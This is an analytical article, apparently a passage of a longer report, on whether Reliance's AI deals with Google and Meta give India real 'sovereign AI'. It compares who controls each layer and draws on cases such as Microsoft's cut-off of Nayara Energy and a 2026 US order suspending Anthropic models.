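By August 2025, Ambani was promising in Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2025) that Reliance Intelligence and its foreign partners would deliver "India-first compliance for AI". At that point he used the word "sovereign" only for the Meta venture. Neither Reliance Industries nor Google called Gemini sovereign, but in the October release Reliance Industries described the agreement on Google's TPUs as "in line with" its plan for "sovereign compute capabilities", even though Google designs the chips.

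Ambani's best-known line on AI sovereignty is "India cannot afford to rent intelligence," which he said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He seems to have been objecting mainly to the price, though the line sounds like a rejection of what Google sells. In his next sentence, in the text FinTech BizNews published as *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026), he promised to cut the cost of intelligence as sharply as Jio had cut the cost of data.

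In the same speech, he pledged that Jio and Reliance would invest ₹10 lakh crore over seven years. That is about ₹1.43 lakh crore a year, almost exactly Reliance's total capital spending in the year to March 2026, so the group would have to double its investment or cut heavily elsewhere. Chips usually account for more than half the cost of an AI data centre, so much of the money would probably go to American suppliers.

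At the June 2026 AGM he went further, saying that self-sufficiency in energy and AI "must become our national missions". But he set a stricter standard for energy than for AI. According to the text in FinTech BizNews, he called Reliance's clean-energy business "fully sovereign" because it would use no imported fuel and no "foreign technology". Reliance's work with Google relies on foreign technology, so none of it would meet that standard.

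### Partnership, renting and wide use

Ambani answers that "No company, however large, can build the future alone". He wants to combine the best foreign technology with Indian infrastructure, execution, expertise and governance. There is considerable support for this approach. Even the Indian government's AI programme depends on American hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted 38,000 GPUs in the programme's compute facility, all from American firms. An opinion article in ThePrint argued that only a couple of states have the means to build a frontier laboratory, one that can produce models as capable as the world's best. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes India's goal as a hybrid of global innovation and local control.

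Reliance has also replaced foreign technology before. Jio launched its 4G network on Samsung's equipment and later developed its own 5G core, the software at the centre of the network. It plans to do something similar in space, leasing capacity on foreign satellites while it considers building its own. The partnership would fit Ambani's argument well if Gemini were a similar stopgap, but Reliance has not announced a model that could replace it. In February Ambani said only that the group would "aspire" to breakthroughs in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on.

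Critics reply that India does not control a model it can reach only through a foreign owner, even if the model runs in a data centre in India. Amit Shukla, who works on cyber diplomacy at India's foreign ministry, told a conference in New Delhi that a foreign supplier could "feel very upset about you and switch it off", according to ThePrint (2026). Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that "globalization is dead" and urged Indian organisations to try smaller domestic and open-source models, Outlook Business reported. Both were talking about foreign AI in general, not Reliance. Vembu has a commercial interest, since Zoho competes with American software companies.

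Others think ownership matters less than use. The economist Badrinarayanan Gopalakrishnan, a former head of trade at the government think tank NITI Aayog, told Governance Now's *AI* that India's strength lies "not in copying global AI models" but in systems that solve problems for billions of people. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has similarly argued for leaving the biggest models to Silicon Valley. On this view, a clinic that uses Gemini to explain a prescription in Odia has already gained the main benefit, and it can change models later. Ambani came close to this position in February, when he said the contest had moved from having the best model to building the strongest ecosystem.

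The free Gemini subscriptions are easy to defend on these grounds, but wider use makes losing access more damaging. An expert quoted in Business Today (2026) warned that losing ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would immediately disrupt the work of Indian companies and researchers and raise their costs. The case for wide use therefore depends on how easily India could replace a foreign model, which is also the critics' main concern.

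### Who controls each layer

AI sovereignty "runs in layers", as ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) puts it. The table compares Gemini in the planned Google cloud region with Llama on machines that Reliance runs itself. The Llama setup is roughly what Reliance has promised customers of the Meta venture.

| Layer | Gemini in the Google region | Llama on Reliance's machines |
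|---|---|---|
| Site | Reliance | Reliance |
| Power | Reliance | Reliance |
| Network | Jio | Jio |
| Chips | Google and NVIDIA design them; owner not public | NVIDIA designs them; Reliance has them |
| Cloud software | Google | Reliance, or a supplier it chooses |
| Model | Google | Meta made it; Reliance keeps a copy |
| Customer data | Customers own it; Google's systems process it | Customers own it; Reliance's systems process it |
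| Applicable law | Indian law, and US law through Google | Indian law, and US export law on the chips |

In the Google region, Reliance controls the layers that take years to build, while Google controls those that can be switched off remotely. The most important of these is the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to start and stop machines, install updates and check who may use them. Rising Kashmir's *The Sovereignty Mirage* argues that a program running in Hyderabad still depends on an American control plane, which an order from Washington could restrict or cut off.

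Owning the site gives Reliance some bargaining power. Google has no other customer for the Jamnagar region and could not easily move its equipment out of a building that Reliance owns and powers. That should discourage Google from withdrawing over a commercial dispute, but it would help Reliance much less if a government ordered Google to stop.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

This has already happened to Nayara Energy, another refiner in Gujarat. Nayara runs a 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery at Vadinar, on the same stretch of coast as Reliance's, and has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine.

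By 28 July Microsoft had cut off Nayara's access to its email and Teams. Nayara complained that it could no longer reach "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" even though its licences were fully paid, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). WorldECR (2025) reported that Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing.

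The court did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to act, although Nayara said the case had ended in its favour. Rediff (2025) reported that the court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, Microsoft said it was committed to its Indian customers and was still in talks with the EU.

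The refinery did cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Losing email for a few days is a nuisance, but losing AI agents that manage orders, stock and deliveries would do a company much more harm.

Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. An American supplier stopped serving an Indian company because of its own interpretation of European law, and storing the data in India would not have prevented that. Reliance has more influence over its suppliers than Nayara does, but it was also a large buyer of Russian crude in 2025, so sanctions are a risk for it too. The speed of the restoration is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that an Indian court can put useful pressure on a supplier with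 a large Indian business, at least when the supplier is free to reverse its decision.

### If someone withdrew Gemini

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI supplier, to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it disagreed with the decision and had received no specific details of the government's security concern.

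The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that such an order can also cover models built into a company's internal tools and agents. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

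The order depended on the user's nationality, so moving the servers to India would have made no difference. A similar order about Gemini would cover nearly everyone Reliance serves from Jamnagar. Google would have to stop providing the model, and Reliance could not run it alone because it has no usable copy of Gemini's parameters.

Llama is different because neither Meta nor the US government has a technical means of disabling a copy that Reliance has already downloaded. American export rules have also generally not applied to openly published parameters. Reliance could still breach Meta's licence, but Meta would have to sue to enforce it, which is slower than revoking access. But the copy would get no further improvements. Officials and experts at the conference where Shukla spoke also warned that open models would soon stop improving and that India could lose access to new ones.

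The Meta venture therefore fits Ambani's argument better, but it is small. Reliance owns 70% of it and Meta 30%, and together they initially committed ₹855 crore, less than a thousandth of the ₹10 lakh crore pledge. Ambani's promise of "full model transparency" is also too strong, because Meta publishes Llama's parameters but not the data it used to train them.

A fallback can be useful without matching Gemini. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* makes this case for Indian models, which are well behind the American ones but would keep basic services going. An older Llama could probably still sort a wholesaler's emails and look up its orders, but it would do worse on tasks with many steps, where mistakes accumulate.

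### American law and the chips

Washington's influence over chips works more slowly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs, according to a KPMG partner quoted in Business Today (2026). Reliance's first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar could power more GPUs than that. The rule would also have barred a large cloud company from putting more than 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a country like India, which could have constrained Google at both Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam.

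The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, although Baker McKenzie later noted that it had not formally done so. American officials have since drafted a different system, which Tom's Hardware says has tiers based on order size. Shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s would get quick approval, while medium-sized projects would need advance authorisation and might have to accept American inspectors on site. Reliance's first batch of around 20,000 chips would probably fall in the middle tier.

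Chips that have already arrived keep working after a ban on new sales, which gives Reliance time to adapt. A July 2026 screening system for NVIDIA's buyers might even help Reliance. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) says that start-ups and smaller cloud companies in India could face delays, and that some of them may rent from Reliance.

The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities with a valid warrant or court order require cloud companies under US jurisdiction, including Google, to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even when the servers are abroad. Whether the law reaches a particular record at Jamnagar would depend on who runs the systems and who holds the encryption keys. An American court can probably order Google to produce any record it can read, but if only Reliance has the key, Google could hand over only encrypted data. Data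 on Reliance's own Llama machines would be harder to reach, because owning part of a joint venture does not by itself give Meta control of the venture's customer records.

### Google's answer and the cost of switching

Google sells products designed to address these worries. One lets customers choose where Google stores their data and keep the encryption keys outside Google's systems. With another, Google Cloud Dedicated, a local company operates the cloud, as a subsidiary of the defence group Thales does in France. Google also offers Gemini on an air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google or the internet.

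The air-gapped version would protect Reliance best against a sudden cut-off, because Google could not disable it remotely. But Reliance would still need Google for updates and repairs, and would breach its contract if it used Gemini after Google withdrew the licence. Neither company appears to have said that Jamnagar will use any of these products, and Pichai's use of the word "dedicated" doesn't mean that Reliance has bought Google Cloud Dedicated.

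Without them, Reliance's protection is its ability to switch to other models or chips. Connecting an app to a different model can take an afternoon, but retesting it takes far longer, particularly in a bank or a hospital. The Indian Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that companies that moved away from Anthropic's models in June were unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Software written for TPUs would also need changes before it ran well on NVIDIA's chips.

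Reliance is better placed than most Indian companies to bear these costs. It is installing its own NVIDIA chips, has a venture built around Llama and already buys AI from OpenAI. If it regularly tested its most important services on Llama, losing Gemini would be expensive but manageable. Reliance has not said whether it runs such tests. A small business that bought a ready-made Gemini agent from Reliance would depend on Reliance having done them in advance.

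### What "India-first governance" means

Ambani used the phrase "India-first governance" at both the 2025 and 2026 AGMs without defining it. It might mean that Indian law applies, that Indian staff run the systems, or that Reliance decides what the AI may do. Indian law already applies to any business in India, and the country has no general AI law that would give the phrase a more specific meaning.

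Ambani came closest to a policy in February 2026, when he listed "Responsibility, security, data residency and trust" among Jio's core guarantees. Data residency means keeping data in the country, which is easy to check but would not have helped Nayara. Jio was more concrete at the June AGM, where it promised that the assistant in its MyJio app would act only with the customer's consent, log every action and ask for confirmation before any payment. Those are sensible rules for a shopping and billing assistant, and they apply whichever company's model it uses.

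Pichai did not mention AI safety in his August 2025 message or his statement in the October release. When Ambani announced the partnership, he did not say who would test new versions of Gemini before Reliance's customers used them, or who would be responsible if an agent caused harm. To give "India-first governance" practical force, the companies would have to agree on who can suspend the service at Jamnagar, how much notice Reliance would get, and whether it could keep running the last version while it moved its customers elsewhere. Their contract may cover all of this, but they have not published it.
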